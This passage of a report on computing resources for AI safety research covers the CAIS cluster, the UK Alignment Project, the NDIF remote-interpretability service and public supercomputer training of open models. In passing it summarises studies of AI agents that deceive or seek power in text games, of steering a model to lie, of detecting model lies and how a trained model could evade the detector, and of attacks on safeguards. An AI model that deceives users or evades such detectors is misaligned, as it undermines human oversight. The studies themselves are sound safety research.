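| Generalisation | Why a model that learns "A is B" may not learn "B is A" | GPT-3 and Llama |
| Attacks on safeguards | Whether users can bypass or remove a model's refusals | Llama 2 and closed models, including GPT-4 |
| Backdoors | Hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour | Text classifiers and game-playing agents |
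| Software security | Android malware and flaws in source code | Models trained on program code and app data |

At least five of the papers are interpretability research, and David Bau of Northeastern University is an author of three of those. All five had to use open-weight models because interpretability research requires access to a model's internals. The papers that tested closed models studied only the models' answers or used the fine-tuning services that the companies sell.

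The list also mixes academic work with CAIS's own. It includes an automated attack on safeguards, a benchmark called MACHIAVELLI and a paper on controlling honesty, all of which CAIS's review of 2023 presents as highlights of its own research. The total of 109 papers therefore covers more than the work outside academics did on the cluster.

### Three studies and the GPUs they needed

*Representation Engineering*, the honesty paper by Zou, Phan and colleagues, is the best-known interpretability study on the list. The team tested whether they could find a model's honesty in its activations and then change it. They gave the model pairs of contrasting prompts, such as instructions to be honest and to lie, and recorded the activations for each. They then looked for the direction in which the two sets of activations differed most consistently. Adding that direction to the activations during a new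 conversation made the model more honest, and subtracting it made the model lie.

They also used this approach on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test built around common misconceptions. With the largest model, Llama 2 70B, the answer that scored highest along a truthfulness direction was correct about 70% of the time, while the answer the model rated most probable was correct about 30% of the time. The direction may not represent truth itself, since it could track some other property that tends to accompany true statements in the chosen examples.

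A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so it could fit on two of the cluster's GPUs. It would not fit on four older GPUs with 24 gigabytes each, though they could run the 13-billion-parameter version. The large memory on each of the cluster's GPUs may have helped more than the number of GPUs, which was 256.

MACHIAVELLI, by Pan, Chan and colleagues, tests whether AI agents that pursue a goal also deceive, harm people or seek power. The team collected 134 text adventure games with more than half a million scenes, used GPT-4 to label what each choice involved, and derived 13 measures of ethical behaviour from the labels. They compared small agents trained by trial and error to score points with agents based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They found some tension between scoring points and behaving ethically. Instructing the language-model agents to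 act morally reduced the harm they did but also lowered their scores somewhat.

Because GPT-4 ran on OpenAI's computers and the trained agents were small, a lab with a few GPUs could have done this study if it could pay OpenAI's fees. The main difficulty was choosing the games and checking that the labels were right. The games also reward bad behaviour more often than most jobs do, so the scores are weak evidence of how often an agent would deceive someone at work.

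Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues studied whether someone who sees only a model's answers could tell that it had just lied. They defined a lie as a false statement from a model that demonstrably "knows" the truth, for instance because it answers correctly when nobody has told it to mislead. After a suspected lie, they ask the model a fixed set of 48 yes-or-no questions, most of them unrelated to the subject of the lie. A simple statistical classifier (logistic regression) then estimates from the answers whether the model lied.

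The team trained the classifier only on GPT-3.5, prompted to give false answers to factual questions. It also worked on other models, on models fine-tuned to lie, and on lies a model told while playing a salesperson. It is less clear why the unrelated answers change after a lie, and a developer who knew the questions could train a model to pass the test. The classifier can run on a laptop, and the largest open-weight model in the study, with about 30 billion parameters, fits on one A100.

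So a well-equipped university lab could have done all three studies without the cluster. Using it was easier to justify for other papers on the list. HarmBench tested 18 kinds of attack against 33 models and defences, or almost 600 combinations. Each test needs only modest computing, but together they would occupy four GPUs for a long time. The American and British safety institutes later used HarmBench when testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Researchers who are short of machines can also easily shrink this kind of broad comparison, which fits what CAIS's users said about scope.

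### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million. The founding backers included the institute's Canadian counterpart, Schmidt Sciences, two British public research funders, Anthropic, and Amazon Web Services (AWS), whose parent company is a large investor in Anthropic. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2025), AWS offered up to £5 million in cloud credits. At an assumed £3 per GPU-hour, the full amount would buy about 1.7 million GPU-hours, somewhat more than the largest allocation in UK Research and Innovation's open call.

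OpenAI added £5.6 million in February 2026, when Microsoft also joined (UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026)). The total rose to £27 million.

The UK AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications for alignment research funding from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60. About one application in 13 succeeded, a rate similar to that for time on the Webb telescope. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million.

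Applicants had to address either how to prevent AI systems from taking dangerous actions even when the systems attempt them, or how to design systems that don't attempt them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* divides these two problems into questions for particular disciplines, arranged roughly from most theoretical to most empirical, and invites people from other fields to apply.

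Some of the grantees need far more compute than others. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the economics of incentives and information to AI systems, including what a system should remember or forget. Much of that work needs no GPUs. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, will have to train models to build a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a new optimiser, a procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training. They hope to predict which of many possible solutions training will reach, and plan to test this "at meaningful scale".

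The economists are a good example of a possible change in research agenda, because the fund set out to attract people who had never worked on alignment. But a grant and an invitation may explain their move better than cloud credits do. Shortlisted teams also spent four weeks revising their proposals with a "research sponsor", according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*. A sponsor's suggestions can change a project's research question more than additional compute can.

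### What is known about the credits

The Institute's announcement does not break down who received AWS credits or what they ran. Some early papers give a partial picture. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) acknowledges grants from the Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving, an American charitable funder, but does not mention cloud credits. (Midtraining is a stage between pre-training and fine-tuning, in which developers train a model on selected documents.)

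*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes the work as "made possible only" because the Institute gave the team access to Isambard-AI. The team also used credits from OpenAI and Anthropic to generate training documents and judge the results with the companies' models. So even with a public machine, the experiment relied on closed models that outsiders may not be able to use in the same form later.

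These two acknowledgements suggest that safety researchers combine whatever support they can get, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one source.

Researchers also cannot count on a regular supply of computing. The UK AI Security Institute had said that it would open a second round in summer 2026, but *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme is unlikely this year, although the Institute expects to offer other academic grants.

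### Company money and independence

AI companies could influence which projects the fund supports, and grantees who want more money or credits may avoid offending them.

Under the application guidance, funders could have influenced which projects were chosen. A panel independent of the research sponsors assessed the full proposals, but each funder could also score applications by its own criteria. One selection criterion was how the research fitted "industry or regulatory needs". OpenAI said its money would not influence the choice of projects, only let the fund support more of them, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*. That is plausible for the first round, because the Institute had planned to make its decisions in November 2025, three months before OpenAI joined. The same reasoning does not apply to Anthropic and AWS, which were funders from the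 start.

The fund's advisers also have ties to the companies. One adviser, Carnegie Mellon University professor Zico Kolter, holds a Schmidt Sciences safety grant and sits on OpenAI's board, according to the university's *Kolter Joins New $10M AI Safety Science Program*. Another is a visiting researcher at Google DeepMind. The field is small, so qualified advisers without such ties would be hard to find, and the companies know a lot about which methods would work on their models. These ties do not show that a company blocked a project.

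The fund's subject matter may limit the conflict. It pays for ways to make future systems safer, and a company has little reason to suppress a method it could use itself. Investigating whether one company's current model deceives its customers would be more awkward, and would also fit less well with a call for new safeguards. The most sensitive questions may therefore never reach the panel, which could make company influence hard to see.

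The CAIS cluster supported the 2023 attack paper, which embarrassed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Kolter, who later joined OpenAI's board, was one of the paper's authors. CAIS is a charity, but it has interests of its own. It has campaigned for AI legislation through its sister organisation and said in 2023 that it was advising Elon Musk's company xAI. Researchers using the cluster could have reason to hesitate over a paper that undermined CAIS's policy positions, though the company whose model they were testing would have no control over their GPUs.

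### Whether lending compute speeds up AI

Some people who worry about advanced AI object to giving academics any more computing, because GPUs provided for safety research can just as easily be used to train more capable models. If capabilities advance faster than safety methods, a programme meant to reduce risk could increase it.

Academic clusters are too small to compete directly with the leading companies. The European laboratory proposed by the Centre for Future Generations, for example, would have about 1,600 times as many GPUs as CAIS. The greater concern is that academics publish their methods, so a company could take a more efficient training technique developed on 64 GPUs and apply it to 100,000. The benefit to capabilities would then depend on the company's machines and hardly at all on the size of the academic cluster.

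Silverstein and Ganguli's project shows how closely safety and capabilities research can be connected. They want to steer training towards safer solutions, but will also test whether a change to the model's design makes training faster and improves performance. Success could make every kind of model cheaper to train. The project might still suit an alignment fund if predictable training helps safety more than faster training helps capabilities. Nobody can measure in advance whether it will.

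CAIS restricts the topics researchers can use its cluster to study. This rules out a team that openly wants to build a stronger chatbot, but works less well for research with mixed effects. The cluster's list includes a benchmark for agents that use websites and a way to get more useful text representations out of language models. Both have possible safety uses but could also help developers improve their products.

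CAIS's research also points to a problem with its rule. *Safetywashing*, a 2024 CAIS paper, found that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with a model's general capabilities and the compute used to train it. A team could therefore improve a "safety" score just by making a model more capable, so reviewers should ask whether a project would improve safety in a model of the same ability. The correlation does not show that safety research causes advances in capabilities.

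### Funding access to models instead

In 2022 Anderljung, Heim and Shevlane of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British think tank, argued in *Compute Funds and Pre-trained Models* that America's planned National AI Research Resource should give academics "structured access" to trained models in addition to data and compute. Under structured access, a researcher uses a model through an interface that its owner controls and never receives the weights.

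Their case rested partly on cost. The compute needed to train the most advanced models had doubled about every six months since 2012. At that rate it would grow 256-fold in four years, so a public machine that could train a leading model when it opened would soon fall far behind. Researchers could examine a leading model more cheaply by using one a company had already trained. This kind of access also gives them less opportunity to build something dangerous.

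GovAI formally recommended to the American planners that researchers be able to spend their compute budgets on access to models, and that the government look for ways to encourage companies to provide that access. It also called for extra review of larger allocations of raw compute. In a follow-up to Britain's compute review, GovAI (2023) recommended that the British resource also offer access to frontier models.

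The extra review would be simple to administer, but the size of an allocation is a poor guide to its risk. A threshold of 5,000 GPU-hours would require review of *Alignment Pretraining*, which was meant to make models behave better, but could miss a new training method that takes only a few hundred hours to test.

Researchers who use a model through an interface depend on the model's owner. An ordinary interface would have been enough for the lie detector but not for *Representation Engineering*. GovAI's idea could in principle include deeper access, but only if companies agreed to build it. More strong open-weight models have become available since 2022, giving academics another option if they have the GPUs to run them. Raw compute is therefore more useful for safety research than it was when GovAI wrote.

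Access to trained models has become common, mostly as gifts from companies. *After the Award* (2026) lists OpenAI and Anthropic schemes for outside researchers, along with university programmes that hand out credits. Model credits are also a weaker safeguard against speeding up AI capabilities than they were in 2022, when they mainly bought answers to questions. They can now pay for AI agents that write training code and run experiments, so a funder has to ask what the agents will work on, just as it would with GPU-hours.

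## A shared service for studying the internals of large models

GovAI wanted academics to be able to study trained models without holding the weights. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) gives American researchers this kind of access to open-weight models. ("Inference" means running a trained model.) NDIF keeps several models running on public machines, and researchers send it experiments that read or change the models' activations. NDIF's users share one copy of each model, whereas a team that wins GPU-hours on a supercomputer has to load its own.

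David Bau of Northeastern University directs the project. Some of his earlier papers used the CAIS cluster. The grant is $9 million, according to Northeastern's *NSF funds groundbreaking research project led by Northeastern to 'democratize' artificial intelligence*. NSF had committed $6.2 million by August 2025, according to HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*, and the award runs until April 2028. The GPUs belong to the Delta supercomputer in Illinois.

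### One request, step by step

Researchers write their experiments with NNsight, a free extension to PyTorch, which is widely used to build and run neural networks. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, who built both NNsight and NDIF, illustrate it with Llama 3.1 8B. They give the model the words "The truth is the" and use three lines of code to set three neurons in layer 16 to a value of 10 while it processes the last word. The model then reverses the meaning of its answer, for example by continuing with "lie" instead of "truth".

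Before those lines run, NNsight records the experiment's operations and the values each one needs. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call this record an intervention graph. To build it, the researcher's computer downloads only an outline of the model, which gives the size and order of its parts, and doesn't need the weights.

The model's calculation is also a graph of operations and values, so NNsight can connect it to the experiment's graph. A "getter" passes a value from the model to the experiment, and a "setter" passes one back. In the example, a getter takes the activations in layer 16, an operation sets three of them to 10, and a setter returns them so that the later layers use the altered values. Another getter takes the model's final output.

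Each getter links a model value to an experiment operation, and each setter links an experiment value to a model operation. The combined graph of model and experiment can't contain a loop. For instance, an experiment can't read layer 30 and use the result to change layer 10 in the same run, because layer 10 has already finished. A researcher who wants to do this can group two runs into one request and use a value from the first in the second.

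If the researcher adds "remote=True", NNsight converts the graph to text and sends it to NDIF, which queues it for the right model. NDIF splits the largest models across several GPUs, each with a slice of the weights, and sends every GPU the whole graph. When the experiment needs a value that is spread over several GPUs, NDIF assembles it, applies the experiment's operations and splits the result again.

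NDIF returns only the values the researcher has marked to save. In the example, this is the model's output, from which the researcher's own computer picks the most likely next word. Saving too much can make an experiment very slow. A million tokens of text produce about 16 GB of activations at a single layer of Llama 3.1 70B (8,192 numbers per token, at two bytes each). At 60 megabytes a second, downloading them would take four and a half minutes for one layer and about six hours for all 80. If the researcher only wants to know how often the answer changed, the experiment can calculate this on NDIF's machines and return one number.

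The software has changed since Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues described it. NDIF (2025) announced that version 0.5 of NNsight would let researchers run any code inside an experiment and would drop the stand-in objects that recorded each operation. Requests may therefore now differ from those in the paper.

### Sharing one copy of a model

NDIF's users take turns on the same loaded model. A researcher's changes to the activations last only for that researcher's run, so the next person starts with the original model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter model on one GPU with up to 100 simulated users. The median response time grew roughly in proportion to the number of users, and response times became less predictable. The researchers plan to combine several users' requests in a single run.

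Anthropic already had an internal system for inspecting large models remotely, called Garçon. It lets researchers run arbitrary code on a model, so sharing a copy is unsafe and each user needs their own. A company with plenty of GPUs can provide those copies more easily than a public service can.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared NDIF with a machine reserved for one researcher. They timed loading a model and then running activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another, on a batch of 32 short texts. The table gives the times in seconds.

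| Model and step | Booked machine | NDIF |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, loading | 6.0 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, patching one batch | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, loading | 43.6 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, patching one batch | 1.99 | 2.37 |

NDIF saves time because the model is already in memory, but patching is slower because the request and the results travel over a network. The booked machine would catch up after about 114 batches with the 70-billion-parameter model and after about eight with the smaller model. NDIF is therefore best for short experiments on large models.

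These times leave out the wait for a machine, which can last days on a busy university cluster. A booked machine also stands idle while its user thinks about a result, but on NDIF someone else can use that time.

Petals, an earlier project, lets volunteers pool their computers in a peer-to-peer network, with each computer running a few of a model's layers. The experiment runs on the researcher's own computer, so to change an activation, the researcher has to receive it from a volunteer's machine, alter it and send it back. NDIF avoids this transfer by running the experiment where the model is hosted.

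Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues set up private copies of NDIF and Petals on one GPU, with a network that carried about 60 megabytes a second. The two were about equally fast at running a model. NDIF was significantly faster at patching because it returned only a score, though the paper gives these times only in a chart. Using one GPU left out the delays between volunteers, which would slow Petals further. The test also left out Petals' main advantage, which is that a group can run a large model even if no member owns enough GPUs to hold it.

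### Which models fit in memory

NDIF uses one server with eight H200 GPUs and six smaller servers with four A40s each, according to NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box*. That makes 32 GPUs, an eighth of the number in the CAIS cluster. Each H200 has 141 GB of memory (NCSA's *Delta Hardware and Network*), so the eight together have 1,128 GB.

At the usual two bytes per parameter, a model with 405 billion parameters needs 810 GB, which leaves 318 GB for activations and everything else. A model with 564 billion parameters would fill all the memory, leaving none to run an experiment.

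| Model | Parameters (billions) | GB at two bytes each | Fits in 1,128 GB? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 | 140 | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284 | 568 | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 | 810 | Yes |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 | 1,342 | Only at lower precision |
| Kimi K3 | 2,800 | 5,600 | No |

DeepSeek R1 would fit on one H200 server at one byte per parameter, and NDIF offers it. Kimi K3 is too big, because its published files take up 1,560 GB even at about half a byte per parameter. NDIF could run Kimi K3 if it had the use of a second of Delta's eight H200 servers.

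Some large models fit in NDIF's memory. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a recent model that NVIDIA's *Models* lists as downloadable, fits easily. NVIDIA also serves Mistral Large 4, which has a trillion parameters, in a four-bit format that needs roughly 500 GB. But storing parameters in fewer bits rounds them, which slightly changes the activations, so a researcher who finds a mechanism in the rounded model should check that it also exists in the original.

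*Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (Bau, July 2024) argued that models above about 100 billion parameters were in practice out of most academics' reach. Llama 3.1 405B, released that month, was among the most capable open-weight models, and NDIF ran a pilot programme for it. Kimi K3 has seven times as many parameters as that Llama model. GovAI had warned that a public machine built to train leading models would soon fall behind, and NDIF has the same problem just running them.

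Memory also limits how many models NDIF can offer at once. It can't fit both Llama 3.1 405B at two bytes per parameter and DeepSeek R1 at one byte on the same server. NDIF lists both as "warm" and the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models as "hot", which probably means only the smaller two are always loaded. If so, users may have to wait for the 405-billion-parameter model to load, and the times in the earlier comparison wouldn't apply.

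### Who uses it

Researchers can use NDIF without submitting a proposal. They register for a free key (NDIF's *Get Started*) and send requests, some of which take only a fraction of a second. This is about as little paperwork as biologists had when ordering a Cre-lox mouse after 1998. The public machines are for researchers and students with an American affiliation or collaborator, but anyone can use NNsight on their own hardware (NDIF's *The Fabric*).

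So no panel decides whether a question is worth asking, but the operators still influence research by choosing which models to load. A student who wants to compare two versions of Llama can start the same day, while someone who needs a model that NDIF doesn't offer has to persuade the operators to add it or find other machines.

NDIF reports that more than 110 published papers have used NDIF or NNsight, and a separate list of research using NDIF has 32 entries (NDIF). If both counts are up to date, most of the papers used only the NNsight software. NDIF also claims users at more than 100 universities and laboratories (NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*). None of these figures shows how many researchers needed a large model or changed their plans because they could access one.

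*NDIF*, a conference poster for neuroscientists, mentions research on how models represent concepts in several languages, track people's beliefs and process sentences. These are all questions about how models work, but only some bear directly on safety.

### How a model tracks what someone believes

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) studies how a model answers questions about short stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink. The model is asked what one character believes a container holds. For example, if Bob didn't see Carla fill her container, the right answer for Bob's belief about it is "unknown". This matters for safety because a model may need to track what people believe in order to deceive them, and Prakash and colleagues argue that deception is hard to detect from a model's answers alone.

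Prakash and colleagues found that the model labels each character, container and drink by whether it came first or second in the story. To answer the question, the model uses the labels of the character and container to find the label of the drink. It then uses that label to look back through the story for the drink's name. They call each of these steps a "lookback".

To test the last step, the team copied activations from a second story into the original. In one example, the correct answer was coffee in the original and tea in the second story. Copying the activations at layers 34 to 52 made the model answer beer, because they held the label "first" and beer was the first drink in the original. Copying them after layer 56 made the model answer tea, because by then it had replaced the label with the word itself. The team used 80 pairs of stories for each test, and in the later layers the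 swap worked every time.

These results are from Llama 3 70B, which the team ran on two A100s of its own. The team used the same GPUs for a 14-billion-parameter model and used NDIF only for Llama 3.1 405B, stored at one byte per parameter. All three models were good at the task, so the team could have studied the question with the 14-billion-parameter model alone. NDIF let the team look for the mechanism in a much larger model, which made the study more general but didn't create a new research agenda.

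### Whether deep models use all their layers

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) relied more heavily on NDIF. It studied whether models with more layers do new kinds of calculation or spread the same ones over more steps. The team ran most of the experiments on Llama 3.1 70B through NDIF, usually with ten maths problems at a time.

In one experiment, Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer and measured what changed. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model greatly changed how it processed later words, but skipping one in the second half had very little effect on them. The later layers still mattered for the word the model was about to write. The models also didn't use more layers for harder problems. The researchers conclude that the second half mainly refines the next word and that the models underuse it.

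A later study of sixteen models, *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026), urges caution about using measurements of how much each layer adds as evidence for this. Each layer adds its result to a running total, so later layers tend to change the total by a smaller proportion even if they do useful work. Csordás and colleagues also used these measurements, but the problem doesn't affect the skipping experiments.

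Answering the question about depth requires a model with many layers, but that model need not be very large. Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers, compared with 32 in the 8-billion-parameter version. Qwen3.5 27B, one of the sixteen models in the later study, has 64 layers and fits on one 80-gigabyte GPU. Csordás and colleagues also repeated their main results on other Llama and Qwen models. Even Llama 3.1 70B fits on two 80-gigabyte GPUs, so a well-equipped lab could have done the study without NDIF.

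In both studies, then, only the check on Llama 3.1 405B needed more than two good GPUs. NDIF may make more difference to groups without that hardware, but their papers would be hard to tell apart from the rest.

### The European version

A group at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany has built a smaller copy of NDIF. *eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025) describes a six-week pilot that ended in June 2025. The group received 29 applications and chose 16 researchers from seven European countries, partly because they needed to run demanding experiments. The server had eight GPUs with 48 GB of memory each.

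Requests grew from a few a day to more than 700 on the busiest day. Although the researchers had asked for help with demanding experiments, they mostly used GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, and an 8-billion-parameter model. They used the 70-billion-parameter model only occasionally. Many of their requests for new models were for small ones such as Qwen and Gemma 3, though some researchers also wanted larger ones.

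This could mean that interpretability researchers need large models less than they think. It could also be because six weeks is a short time and people usually test an experiment on a small model first. Large models were also less convenient. Some crashed when eDIF spread them over several GPUs, and downloads of activations took up to half an hour. The server also had no built-in way to train sparse autoencoders.

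The server also wasted memory because no two models could share a GPU. GPT-2 needs less than 1 GB but occupied a 48 GB card. The three main models together needed about 160 GB but took up all 384 GB.

About half the users who gave feedback thought eDIF had saved them 10–30% of their time, a third put it at 30–50%, and one person reported more than 50%. These shares suggest that only about six people answered, so they are weak evidence about the other ten users.

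Heithoff and colleagues also tried to run eDIF on a university supercomputer with AMD chips. The chips caused few problems, but the supercomputer gave each job a fixed time limit, and a service like eDIF has to stay on and wait for requests. A government that already owns a large supercomputer would therefore need to set aside part of it to offer something like NDIF. The Ansbach server has stayed open to selected users since the pilot, and the group was negotiating for access to H200s at another university.

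### Repeating a stored experiment

An intervention graph is a text file, so researchers can save it, track changes to it and resubmit it. It records exactly which activations an experiment read or changed. A second group doesn't have to rebuild the first group's computing set-up, which is one of the harder parts of repeating work on a very large model.

Prakash and colleagues published their stories, code and random seeds. They point out that anyone without two A100s can repeat their work on the 70-billion-parameter model through NDIF, so even a critic with no GPUs can check the result.

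A stored experiment is useful only while compatible software and the same model are available. NDIF has already changed NNsight substantially, and NDIF's grant ends in 2028. But the model weights and NDIF's code are public, so another university could restart the service, as Ansbach did. By contrast, only OpenAI can restore the versions of GPT-3.5 it has withdrawn.

Repeating an experiment on the same server also repeats any mistake in the server's software and any effect of rounding the weights. Running it on separate machines with different software would be a stronger test. The graph doesn't show whether the researchers chose fair examples or drew the right conclusion from the numbers.

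### What NDIF can't offer

Researchers can't use NDIF to study the internals of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say that companies could offer the same kind of access to closed models without giving away the weights. Bau suggests that a neutral organisation could host these models and limit how much data leaves the server, so that stealing a large model would take many months or years even with all the users' combined bandwidth. The limit would have to be set carefully, because researchers who save many activations also download a lot of data, but getting a company to agree would be harder.

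NDIF requires each user to have the model provider's authorisation, even for open-weight models. This is a formality for most models, but a developer that restricts downloads could still refuse to authorise a critic.

Researchers can use NDIF for small amounts of training, such as training a probe on Llama 3.1 405B or a small set of extra weights that adjusts the 70-billion-parameter model without changing the original. It isn't suitable for training a model from scratch, because a full run like those in *Alignment Pretraining* would occupy NDIF's only H200 server for months and keep everyone else from using the largest models. NDIF does let users load checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, so they can study how a model changed if another group has trained it and released the checkpoints.

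## Training open models on public supercomputers

NDIF's users study models that someone else has already trained, but some safety questions are about the training itself. If a model deceives its users, researchers need checkpoints saved during training to find out when the deception began, and the training data to trace it to particular documents. They usually need a new training run to test whether another training method would have prevented it.

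Most open-weight models are released without their training data or intermediate checkpoints. Developers of "fully open" models also release the checkpoints, the training code, and either the data or the code to rebuild it. Few universities can pay to train a large fully open model. France and Switzerland have each let researchers use a national supercomputer to train one.

### BLOOM and its million GPU-hours

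BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters, began with a grant of computing time on Jean Zay, a supercomputer that the French government paid for. Le Scao, Fan and colleagues report in *BLOOM* (2022) that the AI company Hugging Face and a group of French researchers in natural language processing built a project called BigScience around the grant. More than 1,200 people registered, and hundreds contributed to its releases. Training took about three and a half months on 384 A100 GPUs and used 1.08 million GPU-hours.

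The grant limited the size of the model. Le Scao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?*, use the usual rule that training takes six operations per parameter for each token. At a third of its top speed, an A100 does about 100 trillion operations a second, so a million GPU-hours provide roughly 370 billion trillion operations. That is enough to train a model with 176 billion parameters on about 350 billion tokens, or a model half that size on twice as many.

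Thirty BigScience working groups shared the decisions. For the training data, the project started with eight of the world's most widely spoken languages. Any three people fluent in another language could add it if they agreed to choose the sources and guide the processing. The final collection contained 1.6 terabytes of text in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages.

In a test on models with 1.3 billion parameters, training on 13 languages instead of English alone lowered the average score on English tasks from 41.7% to 38.6%. Guessing would score about 33%. BigScience accepted weaker English performance because it wanted a multilingual model, but anyone who later used BLOOM to study English had to accept it too.

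Jean Zay also prompted at least one new study. *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?* (2022) compares several basic language model designs, and according to its acknowledgements, early experiments on Jean Zay "sparked this exhaustive study". The team then ran the full study on processors that Google lent it. An acknowledgement is weak evidence, but this one suggests that a public machine led the team to a research question it had not started with. That question was about performance and had little to do with safety.

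### Apertus on Switzerland's Alps

ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) released Apertus, an open language model, in September 2025. It has 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions. Both were trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages, and about 40% of the text was not in English (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, *Apertus*, 2025). The team released the weights, checkpoints, training code, evaluation tests and the code to recreate the training data.

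The 70-billion-parameter run took about three months and over 6 million GPU-hours (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026, *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps*). It used up to 4,096 of the 10,752 Grace Hopper chips in Alps, the Swiss national supercomputer. The largest allocation in UK Research and Innovation's open call, 1.4 million GPU-hours, would have covered less than a quarter of the run. According to EPFL's *Apertus*, CSCS devoted over 10 million GPU-hours in total to Apertus and some more specialised models.

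The research teams, led by Antoine Bosselut and Martin Jaggi of EPFL and Imanol Schlag of ETH Zurich, chose the design, and CSCS staff helped make it work. For example, the researchers wanted an unusual activation function, a small calculation that the model repeats in every layer. The existing code for it crashed at scale, so CSCS engineers wrote a replacement and then made it about 20% faster. If the researchers had received only GPU-hours, they might have chosen a more conventional model.

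The run also affected other scientists. CSCS temporarily moved extra servers to Apertus so that the team could meet its release deadlines. Preparing the training text slowed the shared storage for other users. Someone also used the centre's fast connection to check which websites allowed AI companies to copy them, and internet providers mistook the traffic for an attack. If the providers had blocked the centre's addresses, unrelated projects would have lost access to outside services.

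In July 2026 the team released Apertus 1.5, which can also take in images and audio. According to Swiss AI's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, the team continued training the existing models, the 70-billion-parameter one on another 2 trillion tokens and the smaller one on another 4 trillion, so both kept the original architecture.

### OLMo and the award to Ai2

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, develops the OLMo models. With *Olmo 3* (2025), it released every stage, checkpoint and piece of data behind a family of models with up to 32 billion parameters. Training the largest took 56 days on 1,024 H100 GPUs, or about 1.4 million GPU-hours, so the biggest British allocation would just about cover one such run.

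OLMo is only partly an example of public compute. Ai2 trained one version of the first OLMo model on LUMI, a public supercomputer in Finland. In August 2025, Ai2 won a $152 million award to build open models for science, with $75 million from NSF and $77 million from Nvidia. But the cluster this money paid for did not start running until May 2026, after Olmo 3 came out.

Ai2 announced the cluster in *Open by design* (2026) and credited the project with several finished models, including Olmo Hybrid, which in some cases needs about half as much training data as earlier designs. The cluster was just starting up at the time, so Ai2 probably trained at least some of these models elsewhere. The award may still have paid for the researchers' time.

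The cluster also differs from a user facility, because Ai2 and its university partners decide what to train and other researchers benefit mainly from what the project releases. A private company, Cirrascale, manages the machines near Austin, Texas, according to GeekWire. In March 2026, two months before the launch, Microsoft hired Ai2's chief executive and some of its top researchers. A project like this depends on a small number of people who know how to train large models, and AI companies also want to hire them.

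### Studies of checkpoints and training data

Much of the research on how models change during training has used Pythia, which the volunteer research group EleutherAI released in 2023. EleutherAI trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, without using a public machine. It saved checkpoints throughout and trained every model on the same text in the same order, so researchers can compare sizes without worrying that the models learned from different data.

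Training one model of each size took 136,070 GPU-hours, but *Pythia* (2023) gives the project's total as 544,280. The total was four times as high because EleutherAI trained each size on two versions of the data and then had to retrain every model. An allocation for only the planned runs would have covered half of the GPU-hours the project used.

Researchers can use a language model's activations to predict people's brain activity, and the predictions can be better for one side of the brain than the other. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) studied when this difference appears during training, using ten checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. The earliest checkpoint had been trained on a billion tokens and the last on about 4 trillion, with each trained on roughly 2.5 times as much text as the one before. The difference emerged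 as the model learned the formal rules of language. The study repeated the analysis on two Pythia models to check that the result was not specific to OLMo.

A small lab could not have trained that OLMo model itself. Training it on 4 trillion tokens would take about 13 years on four A100s, according to the 6ND estimate of training compute. Because the checkpoints were available, the researchers only had to run ten of them, each small enough to fit on one GPU.

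Yuan He, formerly at Oxford, also used OLMo's training data to investigate why models can treat logically equivalent facts differently. He found that the difference can depend on how often the names in those facts appear in the training text. Ai2 quotes him as saying that OLMo "uniquely enabled" the work because it is fully open. He could not have counted the names in a closed model's training text, though he could still have observed the inconsistency.

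One of BigScience's 1.3-billion-parameter models scored 43.5% on a set of tasks, while an OpenAI model that the team believed to be the same size scored 45.3%. Le Scao, Wang and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had better training data but could not check because OpenAI kept the data secret.

Language models sometimes memorise passages and repeat them word for word, which can expose private information or infringe copyright. Apertus's developers tested whether a different training method could prevent this. Training normally rewards a model for predicting every token, but their method, called the Goldfish objective, skips this reward for about 2% of tokens. Whether it skips a token depends on the 50 tokens before it, so it skips the same ones each time a passage recurs. The model never learns those tokens from the passage, so it tends to get them wrong when reciting the text.

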